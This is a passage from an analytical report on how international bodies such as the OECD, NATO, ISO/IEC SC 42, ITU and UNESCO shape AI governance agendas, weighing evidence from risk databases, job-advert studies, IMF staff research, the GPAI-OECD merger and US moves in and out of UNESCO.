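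The most covered risks in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's analysis are attacks on AI systems and their security weaknesses, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. The least covered are the welfare and rights of AI systems, risks from interactions between AI systems, the devaluing of human work and culture, concentration of power, and environmental harm. Governance failure should probably be dropped from the top five, because another version of the results, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, warns that the model interpreted that category too poorly for its ranking to be reliable.

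This ranking is a poor baseline for the five hosts because most of the archive comes from the United States, and most of those documents are federal. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues state in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (2024) that its coverage was especially thorough for US federal laws and regulations enacted between 2020 and 2023. They also split large laws into separate entries, so the annual defence authorisation act becomes several documents, one for each distinct AI provision. If the OECD writes about jobs constantly and only a few documents in the archive deal with the devaluing of human work, the contrast would mostly show how the OECD's economists differ from US legislators.

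Risks from several interacting AI systems rank near the bottom, but three of the hosts only took up AI agents from late 2025, and the archive is strongest for earlier years, so it would be expected to contain little on these risks. The model also tends to count a document as covering a risk when the text merely contains governance language. That error would favour UNESCO, whose Recommendation is full of such language, over ISO and IEC, whose standards contain less of it.

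The archive would be better suited to a narrower test of the theory of control by a powerful state. The United States is the largest economy in both NATO and the OECD, and users of the MIT dashboards can separate US documents that became law from those that were only proposed. The laws would show what the US government was prepared to act on. If the mix of risks at NATO or the OECD matched US laws more closely than other members' laws, that would support the theory.

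### Shares and baselines

The Cambridge study's collection has 363 documents from the OECD and 63 from the UN. If 30 documents from each organisation covered the same risk, they would make up 8% of the OECD's documents and 48% of the UN's. A chart of raw numbers would show the two organisations as equally concerned, although the shares differ by a factor of nearly six.

The share is a better measure than the count, but it depends on which documents a researcher includes. If half of the OECD's documents mentioned AI only in passing and a researcher removed them without losing any of the 30, the OECD's share would double to about 17%, even though the OECD had done nothing differently. Shares are also unstable in small collections. If 63 documents are spread evenly over three periods, each period has 21, and one extra document moves the share by almost five percentage points.

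Dividing the host's share by a baseline share for the same risk shows whether the host gives that risk more or less attention than usual. If 10% of comparable documents elsewhere dealt with the risk, the OECD in this example would give it 0.8 times the usual attention and the UN 4.8 times. The choice of baseline can change the result. Pooling the two collections gives a baseline of 14% (60 of 426 documents), which is close to the OECD's share because the OECD produced more of the documents. Averaging the two shares gives 28%. The OECD gives the risk a little over half the usual attention by the pooled baseline and less than a third by the averaged one.

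The best baseline for judging whether a host tilts the agenda is what its member states write about AI at home. If OECD members' national strategies devoted 30% of their attention to jobs and the OECD devoted 45%, membership would not explain the extra 15 points. If both figures were 30%, the OECD would merely be passing on its members' concerns. Comparing international bodies with one another shows which host covers a risk most. Neither comparison shows whether a risk deserves the attention it gets. For that, a researcher could use expert ratings of severity, such as those from the MIT-led survey of 272 experts in 37 countries reported in TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risk categories more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes, so the researcher would need their finer ratings to tell the categories apart.

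### A count that would answer the question

A better count would cover all five hosts separately over the same years, starting in 2019, when the OECD adopted its AI principles. It would separate agendas from outputs and compare only documents of the same type, such as work programmes or speeches. NATO would have almost no documents of some types, and it would be better to leave those entries out than to fill them with press conferences.

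A count of policy documents could use AGORA's inclusion rule, which admits a text only if it deals with AI directly and substantively. That rule would exclude the paper on New Zealand broadband. The count would have to drop AGORA's practice of splitting laws or apply it equally to every host, since UNESCO's eleven policy chapters could otherwise be treated as one document or as eleven.

Coders should then score how far each text goes, not just whether it mentions a risk. In *Most AI governance doesn't govern* (2026), Covi Franklin scored 21 governance instruments from 0 to 3 on 29 kinds of risk, with at most 1 for aspirational language in a preamble. On such a scale, NATO's promise to minimise bias and UNESCO's chapter on gender would no longer count equally. A language model could do most of the scoring, but people would need to check a random sample of each host's documents, because the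 model's errors may be worse for some kinds of prose than others. Six test documents are far too few for this check. Removing organisations' names and logos first would keep assumptions about an organisation such as NATO from affecting how people or the model score its texts.

The national baseline would be the most laborious part. Researchers would need to collect each member's AI strategies and laws, code them in the same way, update them yearly, and decide beforehand how to weight the members. Counting every member equally would test a theory about consensus, while weighting members by the size of their economies would test one about lead states. The researchers would also need to record who paid for each document, because otherwise the OECD's German-funded work on jobs would look like the preference of its staff. Liu's classification of job adverts could supply a matching series on whom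 the hosts hired.

Even then, a persistent gap between a host and its members could reflect either a host effect or a selection effect. Telling the two apart requires knowing who first proposed each topic and when. Outsiders can trace this for many proposals to ITU's conferences, but not for SC 42, whose working documents they cannot access.

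## Who does the work: staff, delegates and lead states

Few secretariats publish their reasons for taking up a subject, but most advertise for staff to work on it, and the adverts list the tasks and training each job requires. Liu, a doctoral candidate at Harvard, treats 630,500 job adverts from 2007 to 2024 as a record of what staff do, and uses them to test the theory that officials follow the priorities of their organisation's most powerful member.

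### Adverts as a record of work

Liu sorted 3,106 adverts by hand into 27 subjects and used them to train a language model, which classified the rest. An advert that covers several subjects is split equally between them, so one on farming, development and trade counts as a third of an advert for each. An organisation's "focus" on a subject is that subject's average share of the adverts the organisation placed in a quarter. A score of 18% for transport could mean that every recruit spends 18% of their time on transport, or that 18% of recruits work on nothing else.

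Human resources officers told Liu that adverts have to be accurate to attract the right people, and that internal rules then hold staff to the advertised tasks. Heads of department write the adverts, while member states usually approve only the budget and the number of posts. The content of the adverts also changes with events, as a good measure should, with mentions of Ukraine jumping after Russia's invasion in 2022.

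Job adverts are an incomplete measure of AI work because they miss officials who switch to AI without a new contract. More importantly, the category "artificial intelligence" lumps together a specialist in biased hiring software and an economist who studies AI and growth. The adverts can therefore show that an organisation took up AI, but not which AI risks it took up.

### Hiring before and after ChatGPT

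Liu compares hiring before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The comparison group is 24 organisations whose work is far from AI, such as the UN's programme on HIV/AIDS and an African bureau for animal health. Liu splits the other organisations by whether their lead state, meaning the member with the largest economy, mentioned AI noticeably more in its annual speeches to the UN General Assembly after the release.

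The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts one change from another:

effect = (change in focus in the group being studied) − (change in focus in the comparison group)

Suppose one group's focus rose from 10% to 36% while the comparison group's rose from 5% to 7%. The effect would be 24 percentage points. Liu's version also adjusts for each organisation's usual level and for anything that affected all of them in a given quarter.

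The focus on telecommunications and AI rose by about 23.7 percentage points where the lead state had raised AI, with no significant rise elsewhere. The effect was stronger where the lead state's economy was much larger than those of the next few members.

The result for climate change was similar. During the 2015 negotiations on the Paris Agreement, organisations whose lead state spoke more about climate increased their climate focus by about 14 points within a year, and the others did not. Liu's February 2026 revision omits the 14-point figure but keeps the finding. The comparison group had only four organisations, so this result is less secure than the one for AI.

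A further test concerns a lead state that lost interest in climate work. After Donald Trump won the US election in November 2016, climate focus in US-led development organisations fell by about 26 points in a year, relative to organisations led by other countries. For all US-led organisations, the fall was about 9 points and not statistically significant. The direction of the 26-point fall is more believable than its size, because no single subject took up as much as 20% of the World Bank's job focus over the whole period, so the Bank could hardly have lost 26 points of climate work. Some of the gap may come from increases in the comparison group.

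### Who moves first

Liu matched the adverts to 342,812 records of contributions to 90 organisations, all earmarked by donors for a particular purpose. More earmarked money for climate did not predict more climate hiring one, two or three years later. If states simply instructed officials, hiring should have followed their money. Liu concludes that officials often act before anyone pays them to.

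That may be right, but the test would miss a grant that paid for a post advertised in the same year, and it covers climate, not AI. Earmarked funds and AI work are clearly linked at the OECD, whose programme on AI and work depends on German money.

Liu also interviewed 14 people, half of them in senior posts, with experience in 11 organisations. An official at the International Labour Organization (ILO) described climate as "where the future lies". A former senior staff member at the Caribbean Development Bank recalled that staff and many members wanted more projects with private companies, but these were very difficult to get on the agenda because Canada was not interested. Work on gender, which Canada favoured, grew. At the IMF, one interviewee complained that new climate economists were "blocking the hiring pipeline" for macroeconomists. Total staff numbers grow by only about 3% a year,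 so taking on a new subject usually means doing less of an old one.

Interviewees also described governments holding officials back. For example, the United States repeatedly warned the ILO against climate work unrelated to labour. The interviews show that officials sometimes anticipate a lead state's wishes, but not that they did so when they took up AI, because none of the 14 interviewees had worked at any of the five host institutions.

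### How much of the result is about AI

Liu counts AI together with telecommunications because the adverts contained few clear cases of AI. AI peaked at less than 0.15% of all job focus, although the UN dominates that average and small agencies could have had higher shares. The model also missed about a quarter of the AI adverts in Liu's accuracy test. Most of the 23.7 points must therefore come from telecommunications, which includes the internet and postal services. Liu argues that organisations may have responded to AI through broader digital work. They may also have had other reasons to hire digital staff.

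Liu's appendix lists 48 organisations whose lead state raised AI. About 45 are European, mostly EU agencies. Most of the 48 have Germany as their lead state because it is the EU's largest economy, so they provide far fewer than 48 separate tests of how officials respond to a lead state.

EU agencies also had a legal reason to hire. An EU law on digital resilience in finance came into force less than two months after ChatGPT's release. It required the EU's banking, securities and insurance authorities, all three of which are in Liu's group, to oversee large technology suppliers. The EU was also negotiating its AI Act. Liu's result held when the European Commission was removed from the analysis, but the agencies that carry out EU laws stayed in.

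The study is meant to exclude organisations with mandates in AI or telecommunications. Yet its appendix lists ITU and the Universal Postal Union among the organisations whose lead state showed no new interest. The group that expanded includes the EU's agencies for cybersecurity and for large IT systems, and its data protection board. Digital hiring at these EU bodies would hardly show that officials were moving beyond their mandates.

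Timing raises another doubt. In a check without the comparison group, focus jumped by 21.4 points when Liu counted the quarter of ChatGPT's release as "after". When Liu left that quarter out, the jump was 10.7 points and no longer significant. If these are calendar quarters, ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that quarter. A department could hardly have decided it needed new staff, obtained approval and placed adverts within that month.

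The most consequential choice concerns the United States. Liu overrides the speech count for three countries (the United States, China and Indonesia) and treats them as not having raised AI governance as a priority, even though the US speech did mention AI. The stated reason for the United States is that its government preferred decentralised regulation and a large role for companies, and gave little priority to international rules. This view was reasonable in 2022 but is harder to defend for the following two years, when the United States led the drafting of the General Assembly's March 2024 resolution on AI. If Liu had followed the speech count, the World Bank, the World Health Organization and many other US-led bodies would have moved into the group that was expected to expand, and the average rise in that group would probably have been much smaller.

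### The five hosts in the data

The OECD, NATO, UNESCO and ITU are all in the group whose lead state showed no new interest in AI. The United States was the largest economy in all four for most of this period, except that China was UNESCO's largest until the United States rejoined in 2023. Liu codes the two countries alike. The data cover only intergovernmental organisations, so they exclude ISO and IEC.

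Liu gives no separate estimates for these organisations, and the data may be too thin to support them. UNESCO has 7,110 adverts, but the OECD, NATO and ITU all rank below the 30th-largest advertiser, which has 1,114, so each averaged at most about 15 a quarter. At that rate, a single advert devoted to AI could move a quarter's figure by nearly seven percentage points.

The theory predicts that the OECD and NATO would not have expanded their AI work after 2022, but both did. The OECD's paper series grew, and NATO bought Maven. One possible explanation is that existing staff produced some of the OECD's growth, since its AI principles and working party are older than ChatGPT. Liu's charts fit this explanation, as they label the OECD and UNESCO among the organisations with AI jobs both before and after ChatGPT.

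Other members may also have mattered more than the largest one. Germany paid for OECD work on jobs. Japan chaired the G7 in 2023 and put generative AI on its agenda through the Hiroshima Process. K4DD notes that a Friends Group for that process followed at the OECD in May 2024. A measure that allows only one lead state per organisation cannot capture this, and it also gets some lead states wrong. Liu presents the Asian Development Bank as a channel for Japanese climate policy, but the appendix classifies the bank as US-led because the United States is a member and has a larger economy.

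The United States may also have wanted different things in different places. NATO based much of its AI principles on the Pentagon's, so a government can have little interest in global AI rules and a strong interest in military ones. The US government wanted ITU to do less work on AI governance, yet the ITU secretariat did more. Liu accepts that officials may expand further than a lead state likes. But if they can expand into subjects the lead state never favoured, the theory's main prediction fails. A better test would code what each government wanted from each organisation, using its proposals and budget statements there, before counting adverts.

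### Training and beliefs at the IMF and World Bank

The best evidence that staff expertise shapes what an organisation does comes from the IMF, which keeps long records of who handled which country. Lang, Wellner and Kentikelenis (2024), in *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations*, studied 835 mission chiefs, the officials primarily responsible for the Fund's dealings with a particular country. They coded 15,790 of the Fund's loan conditions from 1980 to 2016, such as limits on public spending.

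A chief might impose many conditions only because they were sent to countries in deep trouble. To rule this out, Lang and colleagues compared chiefs' work across the countries they moved between. They measured whether each chief had attached more conditions elsewhere than those countries' circumstances would suggest, and found that this predicted the number of conditions in the chief's current programme. A chief one standard deviation stricter than average added about 2.2 conditions, or 6%. Countries' economic and political circumstances did not predict how strict a chief they got.

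University training explained part of the difference. Chiefs from economics departments known for strong faith in free markets were more likely to demand spending cuts and liberalisation. The study found no significant evidence that working at the IMF changed their views. This supports the idea that people bring the habits of their profession to a host institution, rather than being reshaped by its culture. However, the IMF recruits mostly economists, so the study cannot show how an economist and a philosopher would differ.

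How easily staff can work with a government also seems to matter. Chwieroth (2012), in *The silent revolution*, compared the training of more than 300 IMF staff with that of over 1,000 officials from 44 developing countries, and found that loans were larger where the two groups had similar training. *Playing Favorites* (2014) also finds that the IMF treated borrowers better when their policy-makers shared its officials' beliefs. Neither result rules out that governments with like-minded officials also had better plans. Chwieroth also reports that staff design a loan programme before the Board sees it, can decline to submit one that the Board might dislike, and keep the key briefing papers confidential. The Board has rarely used its power to reject a programme. OECD staff have a similar advantage whenever they write the first draft of a paper.

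These studies mostly concern how officials carry out a task they already have. *Normative change from within* (Chwieroth 2008) comes closer to agenda-setting. It describes how, from the mid-1980s, IMF staff began to promote the removal of controls on the movement of capital, without active encouragement from management or member states. Many people had blamed Wall Street and the US Treasury for this policy. Leaders can also influence policy. *Partisan technocrats* (Copelovitch and Rickard 2021) found that the IMF required less liberalisation of labour markets when its managing director was left of centre.

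Lang and colleagues cite research showing that World Bank projects were more likely to take account of gender when more women worked on their design, and that changes in the Bank's research programme affected its loan conditions.

*Climate Cascades* argues, against Liu, that staff can lead an organisation away from what its most powerful members want. Officials learn about climate change in one post, take that knowledge to the next and influence their colleagues. The IMF, for example, has called for carbon prices in large economies. Both accounts may be right, because Liu counts new hires and *Climate Cascades* is largely about existing staff. An organisation could stop advertising for climate experts while those it already employs keep publishing.

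Lang and colleagues also found that the chief's outlook had no significant effect when the borrower was a close ally of the United States. If the same is true of AI bodies, staff backgrounds should matter most on subjects that no major government feels strongly about. The OECD's common format for reporting incidents is probably one of these, but ITU's role in AI governance no longer is, now that the United States has tried to end it.

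Nobody has done a comparable study of AI programmes. UNESCO's readiness assessments use the same questionnaire in every country, but the local teams differ, so a researcher could not tell whether a finding reflected the consultant's habits or the country's problems. The OECD's reviews of national AI policy would suit such a study better if the same staff wrote enough of them.

### Who staffs the AI programmes

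The OECD's AI unit belongs to its directorate for science, technology and innovation, but several other directorates also write about AI. Labour economists in the employment directorate produce much of the work on jobs, the Economics Department works on productivity, and education specialists compare AI with human skills. The large share of economic papers in the AI series therefore partly reflects how many economists the OECD already employed. The shift from jobs towards productivity in 2025 could simply mean that one department had more time or money than another.

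UNESCO's social and human sciences staff run its AI ethics programme and share the AI work with the education sector and the communication and information sector. A group of 24 outside experts, chaired by a South African philosopher, prepared the first draft of the 2021 Recommendation. A senior official from South Korea's ministry of science and information technology chaired the expert group behind the OECD's principles. UNESCO's emphasis on dignity and the OECD's on trust and adoption are what we would expect from these chairs, but governments negotiated both texts afterwards and could have changed the emphasis.

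The Korean official, Wonki Min, had also chaired ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference in 2014, yet the OECD's principles don't read like a telecoms document. Gabriela Ramos was chief of staff at the OECD when it adopted its AI principles, and then led UNESCO's social and human sciences sector when member states adopted the Recommendation. The UNESCO text nevertheless has chapters on culture and gender that the OECD's lacks. Both cases suggest that senior people adapt to the host, though neither Min nor Ramos wrote the texts alone, and Ramos reached UNESCO after the expert group had started work.

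ITU's senior officials mostly come from telecoms. Seizo Onoe, head of the standards bureau, was chief technology officer of the Japanese mobile operator NTT Docomo. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the secretary-general, worked on telecoms policy at the US Department of Commerce before joining ITU. Onoe's emphasis on connectivity and digital identity fits his career, though ITU's mandate would have encouraged the same emphasis in anyone.

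NATO's civilian headquarters staff prepared its AI strategy, while a separate NATO agency bought Maven for the alliance's military command. So the people who wrote the principles for responsible AI did not choose the largest publicly known AI system those principles cover. This may be another reason the review board's role in that purchase is hard to determine.

UN officials from different host institutions also write texts together. K4DD describes an inter-agency working group on AI, led by ITU and UNESCO, to which interested UN bodies each send a senior official. The group was largely responsible for the UN system's white paper on AI governance. Such groups make it harder to attribute a text to one secretariat, because staff learn one another's terms and priorities.

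| Host | Who runs the AI work | Who attends for the members | What companies can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Technology policy staff, with labour, productivity and education specialists | Mainly economy, digital and communications ministries | Advise through a recognised business body; join expert groups |
| NATO | Civilian headquarters staff; procurement agency; military command | Defence and foreign ministries; one nominee per ally on the review board | Sell systems and give advice |
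| SC 42 | ANSI's office, with outside experts | National standards bodies | Supply the experts who draft |
| ITU | Standards, development and general secretariat staff | Communications ministries and regulators | Join as members and submit proposals |
| UNESCO | Social science, education and communication staff | Education, science, culture and foreign ministries | Advise through a business council |

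Trade unions, civil society groups and internet engineers also have recognised advisory bodies at the OECD. None of them can vote.

### Company experts in SC 42

Companies have the most direct role in SC 42. Under ISO's rules, experts in a working group act in a personal capacity rather than as representatives of the country that nominated them, but their employers usually pay for their time and travel. Nationality can also reveal little about a person's professional ties. The subcommittee's first chair, an American working with an American secretariat, represented no company in that role but had been a senior director at Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment.

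Countries in SC 42 vote only after experts have spent months or years on a draft. A multinational company can take part through several countries, which smaller organisations can rarely do. For example, its German subsidiary can join the German committee and its Japanese subsidiary the Japanese one. EU law funds consumer groups and trade unions to take part in European standards work, but at ISO such groups generally have to find the money themselves.

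Company influence could explain why so many of SC 42's projects concern testing, quality and management processes, which companies can use to sell products and satisfy regulators. It could also explain why ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company set its own fairness objectives. But standards bodies wrote this kind of document long before AI, and a technical standard is a poor tool for dealing with job losses. Comparing the projects that company experts proposed with those that academics or government agencies proposed would test the explanation, but outsiders cannot make this comparison because ISO publishes neither the experts' names nor their employers.

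### The dispute over facial recognition at ITU

At ITU, companies can propose standards under their own names. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported, citing leaked documents, that the Chinese companies ZTE (network equipment), Dahua (security cameras) and China Telecom were among those proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. Human rights advocates objected that such standards could spread surveillance technology without adequate privacy safeguards. The proposals mattered because developing countries often adopt ITU standards as policy, and some buy their equipment from Chinese suppliers.

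Under ITU's procedures, such proposals can become standards without a vote of governments. A study group sends out a draft technical standard for a four-week comment period, and the draft becomes a standard if nobody raises a substantive objection. Both states and member companies can comment. Drafts with implications for policy or regulation follow a slower procedure in which governments decide. The study group judges which procedure applies, and a standard for facial recognition cameras could plausibly fall under either.

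The dispute is also an example of companies choosing a host. ISO and IEC already had a subcommittee on biometrics, SC 37, which had worked on face image formats and ways to measure accuracy. Chinese companies could take part there through their national standards body, but at ITU they could submit proposals directly, to an organisation in which developing countries have a large majority. ITU's rules allowed these proposals, but the companies chose the subject. The secretariat would have had little reason to start work on facial recognition on its own initiative, since its core expertise is in networks rather than cameras.

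## What happens when the host or the membership changes

Following one body as it changes hosts, while its subject and most of its members stay the same, tests a host's influence better than comparing different hosts side by side. The clearest case in AI is the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which Canada and France planned in 2018 and which merged with the OECD's AI programme in July 2024. UNESCO is the reverse case, because its mandate stayed the same while the United States left, returned and announced that it would leave again.

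### A climate panel for AI

On 7 June 2018, Canada and France said they wanted to create an International Panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses published climate research for governments. The mandate proposed by the Prime Minister of Canada describes a "global point of reference" for research results and good practice. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019), the mandate was announced at a G7 conference in December 2018.

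The fullest account of what followed is Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024). Andrew Wyckoff, who wrote it, used to direct the OECD directorate that houses the AI unit, which helps explain its inside detail and favourable view of the OECD. It misdates Canada's G7 presidency to 2017 and France's to 2018; a joint declaration published by the Government of Canada gives 2018 and 2019.

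France and Canada presented their proposed AI panel to G7 leaders in Biarritz in August 2019, and every member except the United States supported it. Three months earlier, OECD governments, including the United States, had adopted AI principles. The United States therefore already had an AI forum it liked when it declined to join another.

The United States changed its mind in 2020 and joined GPAI as a founding member. According to Brookings, it wanted to influence GPAI and build a coalition that would isolate China. The Trump administration disliked the association with climate change, so the panel became a partnership. The US government also supported housing the secretariat at the OECD and using the OECD's principles as the foundation. GPAI's most powerful member thus favoured the OECD as host partly for its principles, so there was a selection effect from the start.

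### An OECD address without OECD control

GPAI began work in June 2020 with 15 members. The OECD supplied the secretariat, but two national centres organised the substantive work. FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, a reposted launch notice, describes how they divided it. A centre in Paris, run by the French computing institute Inria, supported the expert groups on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation. A centre in Montreal supported the other groups, which came to cover responsible AI and data governance.

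Brookings argues that this left other members, and even the OECD, without a clear way to contribute, and that members came to see the two founders as in control. Funding made matters worse because governments can easily pay an international organisation but find it nearly impossible to pay another government's research centre. GPAI had attracted members by promising that contributions would be small or voluntary, and the resulting uncertainty led to high staff turnover.

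The experts chose subjects quite unlike the OECD's. OECD's *Working Group on Responsible AI*, an archive of one group's work, lists reports on biodiversity, drug discovery, pandemic forecasting and the algorithms that recommend posts on social media. One project built classifiers for political hate speech using material from two Indian elections. By 2023 there were 150 experts, 56% from science and 21% from industry, according to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023). But in the innovation group, which worked on intellectual property and AI for small firms, 18 of the 33 experts came from industry (GPAI, 2025).

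For four years, OECD staff ran GPAI's meetings but did little to shape its agenda. Canada and France paid the basic project costs, and their centres organised the writers. A secretariat that only convenes meetings seems to have little influence on the choice of subjects.

The OECD also does not deserve credit for every economic item that appeared later. The Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) promised new sources of growth, more competitive economies and jobs two years before GPAI had a secretariat.

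### The dispute over making policy

GPAI's members and experts never agreed on its purpose. At the 2019 G7 summit, France said the panel would have a long-term role in proposing guidelines for AI, and many experts joined on that understanding. The United States and some large European governments insisted that officials with formal mandates should set norms in places such as the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI should supply practical tools for carrying them out.

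The experts made recommendations anyway. In 2021 they published advice to governments on AI and climate change. In the title of a July 2023 report, they argued that developers should have to provide detection mechanisms as a "condition of public release" for the most advanced foundation models, which is close to drafting a law. According to the archive, the group's work on social media influenced both the EU's AI Act and the G7's Hiroshima Process, though the archive does not trace which clauses came from that work.

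The OECD set up its own network of AI experts in 2020, the same year as GPAI. Brookings describes how that network's definitions, classification scheme and work on incidents attracted experts who were frustrated with GPAI. This account comes from a former OECD director, who might be expected to tell it that way, but the overlap between the two bodies is not in doubt, since members gave it as a reason for the merger.

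### The lapse of the hosting agreement

The OECD hosted the secretariat until December 2023 under a memorandum of understanding with Canada and France. The concept note for the merger, GPAI (2024), records that talks on a new memorandum failed during 2023 and that members extended the arrangement by six months, to 30 June 2024.

A working group that began with 18 interested members met five times between January and May. It proposed either keeping GPAI's structure and finding a secretariat outside the OECD, or creating a joint partnership with the OECD under GPAI's name. GPAI's executive council chose the joint partnership on 7 March. The council approved the final terms on 26 June and gave ministers two days to object. The merger became public at a meeting in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July.

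Its terms moved most of the control to the OECD and to governments:

- The partnership operates under the OECD's rules of procedure, including those for budgets and for carrying out the work programme.
- Governments meet in a Plenary, which decides by consensus. It approves the work programme and must approve any report before publication under GPAI's name.
- The OECD secretariat drafts an outline of each report, consults experts and members on it, and then writes the full document.
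- New members must adhere to the OECD's Recommendation on AI and win the agreement of every existing member.

The last condition hardly affected existing members, because each had already accepted either the Recommendation or principles copied from it word for word. It does restrict newcomers, who cannot join on the basis of another text. The note also set an annual fee of €20,000 for members that do not pay into the OECD's main budget, down from €54,000.

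Under these terms, the OECD went from supplying GPAI's staff to running the body, so GPAI did not really move from one host to another. That change should affect what the secretariat drafts and what governments will approve. The approval rule alone is a serious constraint, because a report calling for conditions on the release of foundation models would now need the consent of every member, including those with large AI companies.

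The centres kept some independence. Their own governments still fund them, and they can run projects outside the official programme under an affiliated brand, after members have had three weeks to comment. This allows a second comparison, between work the OECD secretariat drafts and work the centres lead, in the same years and for the same members.

### The programme before and after

The new partnership's first ministerial declaration, agreed in Belgrade in December 2024, suggested little change (GPAI, 2024). It listed labour, data governance, intellectual property, risk, the environment and agriculture, much of which the old groups had covered. It added biotechnology and the gaps in AI between richer and poorer countries.

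The programme soon looked different. In February 2026 the ministers of Singapore and South Korea, as co-chairs, summarised members' priorities in GPAI (2026) and named six projects. At least three extended tools the OECD already ran: a database of national policies, a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, and a framework through which companies report how they follow the Hiroshima code of conduct. The others were continued analysis of new developments such as AI agents, a policy toolkit for governments, and a study of AI in agriculture.

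The centres' 2026 projects look much more like the old GPAI's work. OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* counts nine projects and describes seven. The table compares them with the old groups' work and the February 2026 priorities.

| Old expert group | Work planned for 2024 | Members' priorities, 2026 | Centres' projects, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI | Social media, environment, gender equality, public algorithms | Catalogue of tools | Mentoring for teams that build responsible AI |
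| Data governance | Rights over data used for generative AI; governments as data providers | None named | Government data sharing; access to data for AI training |
| Future of work | Fair work, factory workers, effects on professions | None named | Network of research labs on AI and work; student projects |
| Innovation and commercialisation | Small firms, intellectual property, farming | Data on investment; agriculture | Sharing of good practice in using AI |

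Labour may have disappeared from the members' list because the OECD already had its German-funded programme on AI and jobs. If so, the merger removed a duplicate, as members had hoped. Social media and gender equality have no obvious successor in either 2026 column, although the two projects the OECD does not describe might cover them. The page for the OECD's December 2026 blog post *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* still has all four group names in its site menu, but the newest reports in the responsible AI group's archive date from November 2024.

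The two sides now work together, as in the project on AI agents. The Tokyo centre, which belongs to the Japanese research institute NICT, led the project with the OECD secretariat, and preparations were under way by June 2025, according to NICT's *Report on the Tokyo Center’s Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025). That November the centre presented its plan to collect practical cases, and experts asked for a wider range of regions and subjects, according to NICT's *Report on Participation in the 2025 Autumn GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025). The centre reported its findings to governments in June 2026. OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) followed in September, in the OECD's own series of AI papers.

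That paper draws on interviews with organisations in several regions and sectors about how they build, use and govern agents. The method resembles the centres' case studies more than the surveys and indicators that OECD staff usually favour. So the centres and the OECD influenced each other, though the result was published as an OECD paper.

Delegates also began to review the OECD's other work at GPAI meetings. At the June 2025 Plenary, they commented on chapters about agriculture, health and mobility in a report that the OECD was writing under an agreement with the European Commission. The Commission had ordered the report, so its topics are weak evidence of what GPAI's members wanted.

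### Generative AI and other changes

GPAI's agenda was already shifting before the merger, which weakens the comparison. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, American members asked for a quick analysis of generative AI. The experts held a special meeting on it in May, and days later the G7 asked GPAI to support the Hiroshima Process with practical projects. Five of the 25 projects planned for 2024 had generative AI or generative models in their titles, and four of them were new. The later interest in AI agents continues this shift and probably would have developed without the OECD's influence.

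Members' interest in other subjects had been uneven too. Climate change was one of four priorities that governments had set for the experts, but the centres cancelled the climate session at their September 2023 workshop in Montreal because too few people wanted to attend.

Membership rose from 29 to 44 with the merger. The United States had a new government from January 2025, with different views on regulation and diversity. The OECD was also changing. Its *More partnerships, more insights, better tools* lists the revision of its AI principles, a new partnership with the UN's technology office and its first national AI reviews, all in 2024. The merger also changed the OECD's own groups slightly, since the one on AI futures planned to turn to priorities that it and GPAI had identified (OECD (2025)).

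Most of these changes affected the centres as well. They had the same members, and generative AI reached them at the same time, yet they stayed with data sharing, work and mentoring while the official programme moved towards databases, catalogues and reporting frameworks. The difference therefore probably comes from who drafts and who pays for the work. This fits the OECD's work on incidents, which the host's methods influenced more visibly than its economic mandate did.

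The centres are an imperfect comparison. The merger's terms encouraged them to specialise in practical projects, so a division of labour could produce the same contrast. A list of priorities from a single meeting, even a list that ministers endorsed, is also limited evidence of a programme as a whole.

### UNESCO with and without the United States

The merged partnership kept some distance from UNESCO. At the first ministerial council after the merger, in December 2024, a delegation suggested that the Belgrade declaration refer to UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics. The chair decided against it because members were "not fully aligned"; GPAI (2025) does not name those who objected. UNESCO attended as an observer, and the United States was by then a member of both UNESCO and the partnership.

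The United States left UNESCO at the end of 2018, together with Israel, so China was the lead state when members commissioned, negotiated and adopted the Recommendation. China accepted the text even though its rules against social scoring and mass surveillance concern practices for which Western governments regularly criticise Beijing. This is evidence against strong control by a lead state, which should have produced a text that suited China particularly well. It does not rule out a weaker kind of control, because the Recommendation is not binding and was therefore easier to accept.

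The American departure in 2018 was also a limited shock, because the United States had paid no dues since 2011, when UNESCO's members admitted Palestine. Those dues had made up 22% of the regular budget. The United States lost its vote in the General Conference in 2013 because of the arrears, so its departure removed a delegation but no money or vote there. By then, UNESCO's staff had had seven years to find other donors.

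The United States' return to UNESCO in July 2023 is a better test, because it restored US funding as well as the US vote. Member states approved it by 132 votes to 10, with China among those against. AI was one reason for the return. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, told senators that year that UNESCO was working on rules and norms for AI and that the United States should be there. Here the agenda influenced the membership, which is the reverse of a lead state shaping the agenda.

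UNESCO's AI work did not visibly shift afterwards. Its guidance on generative AI in education appeared in September 2023, too soon for American diplomats to have influenced it much. The tools and guides it worked on through 2025 either carried out instructions from 2021 or continued its established work on schools and gender equality. In November 2023 the members, now including the United States, commissioned another ethics text, this one on technology that reads or alters brain activity. They adopted it two years later, after the United States announced that it would leave again.

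The State Department announced the withdrawal in July 2025, objecting to what it called divisive social and cultural causes, to the UN's development goals and to the admission of Palestine. It did not specifically criticize UNESCO's AI work, although the Recommendation's chapters on gender and diversity are the kind of text the administration dislikes. Under UNESCO's rules, the exit takes effect at the end of December 2026.

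A stable programme fits the theory that mandate and staff set the agenda, and it fits equally well with the view that adopted texts are hard to change. Any government that returned in 2023 found a Recommendation already in force and tools already built on it. The United States had also been back for only two years when it gave notice that it would leave, which is a short time in a body whose full membership meets every second year. ChatGPT was released eight months before the United States rejoined, so even a visible shift in the programme would have been hard to attribute to its return.

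### The AI summits

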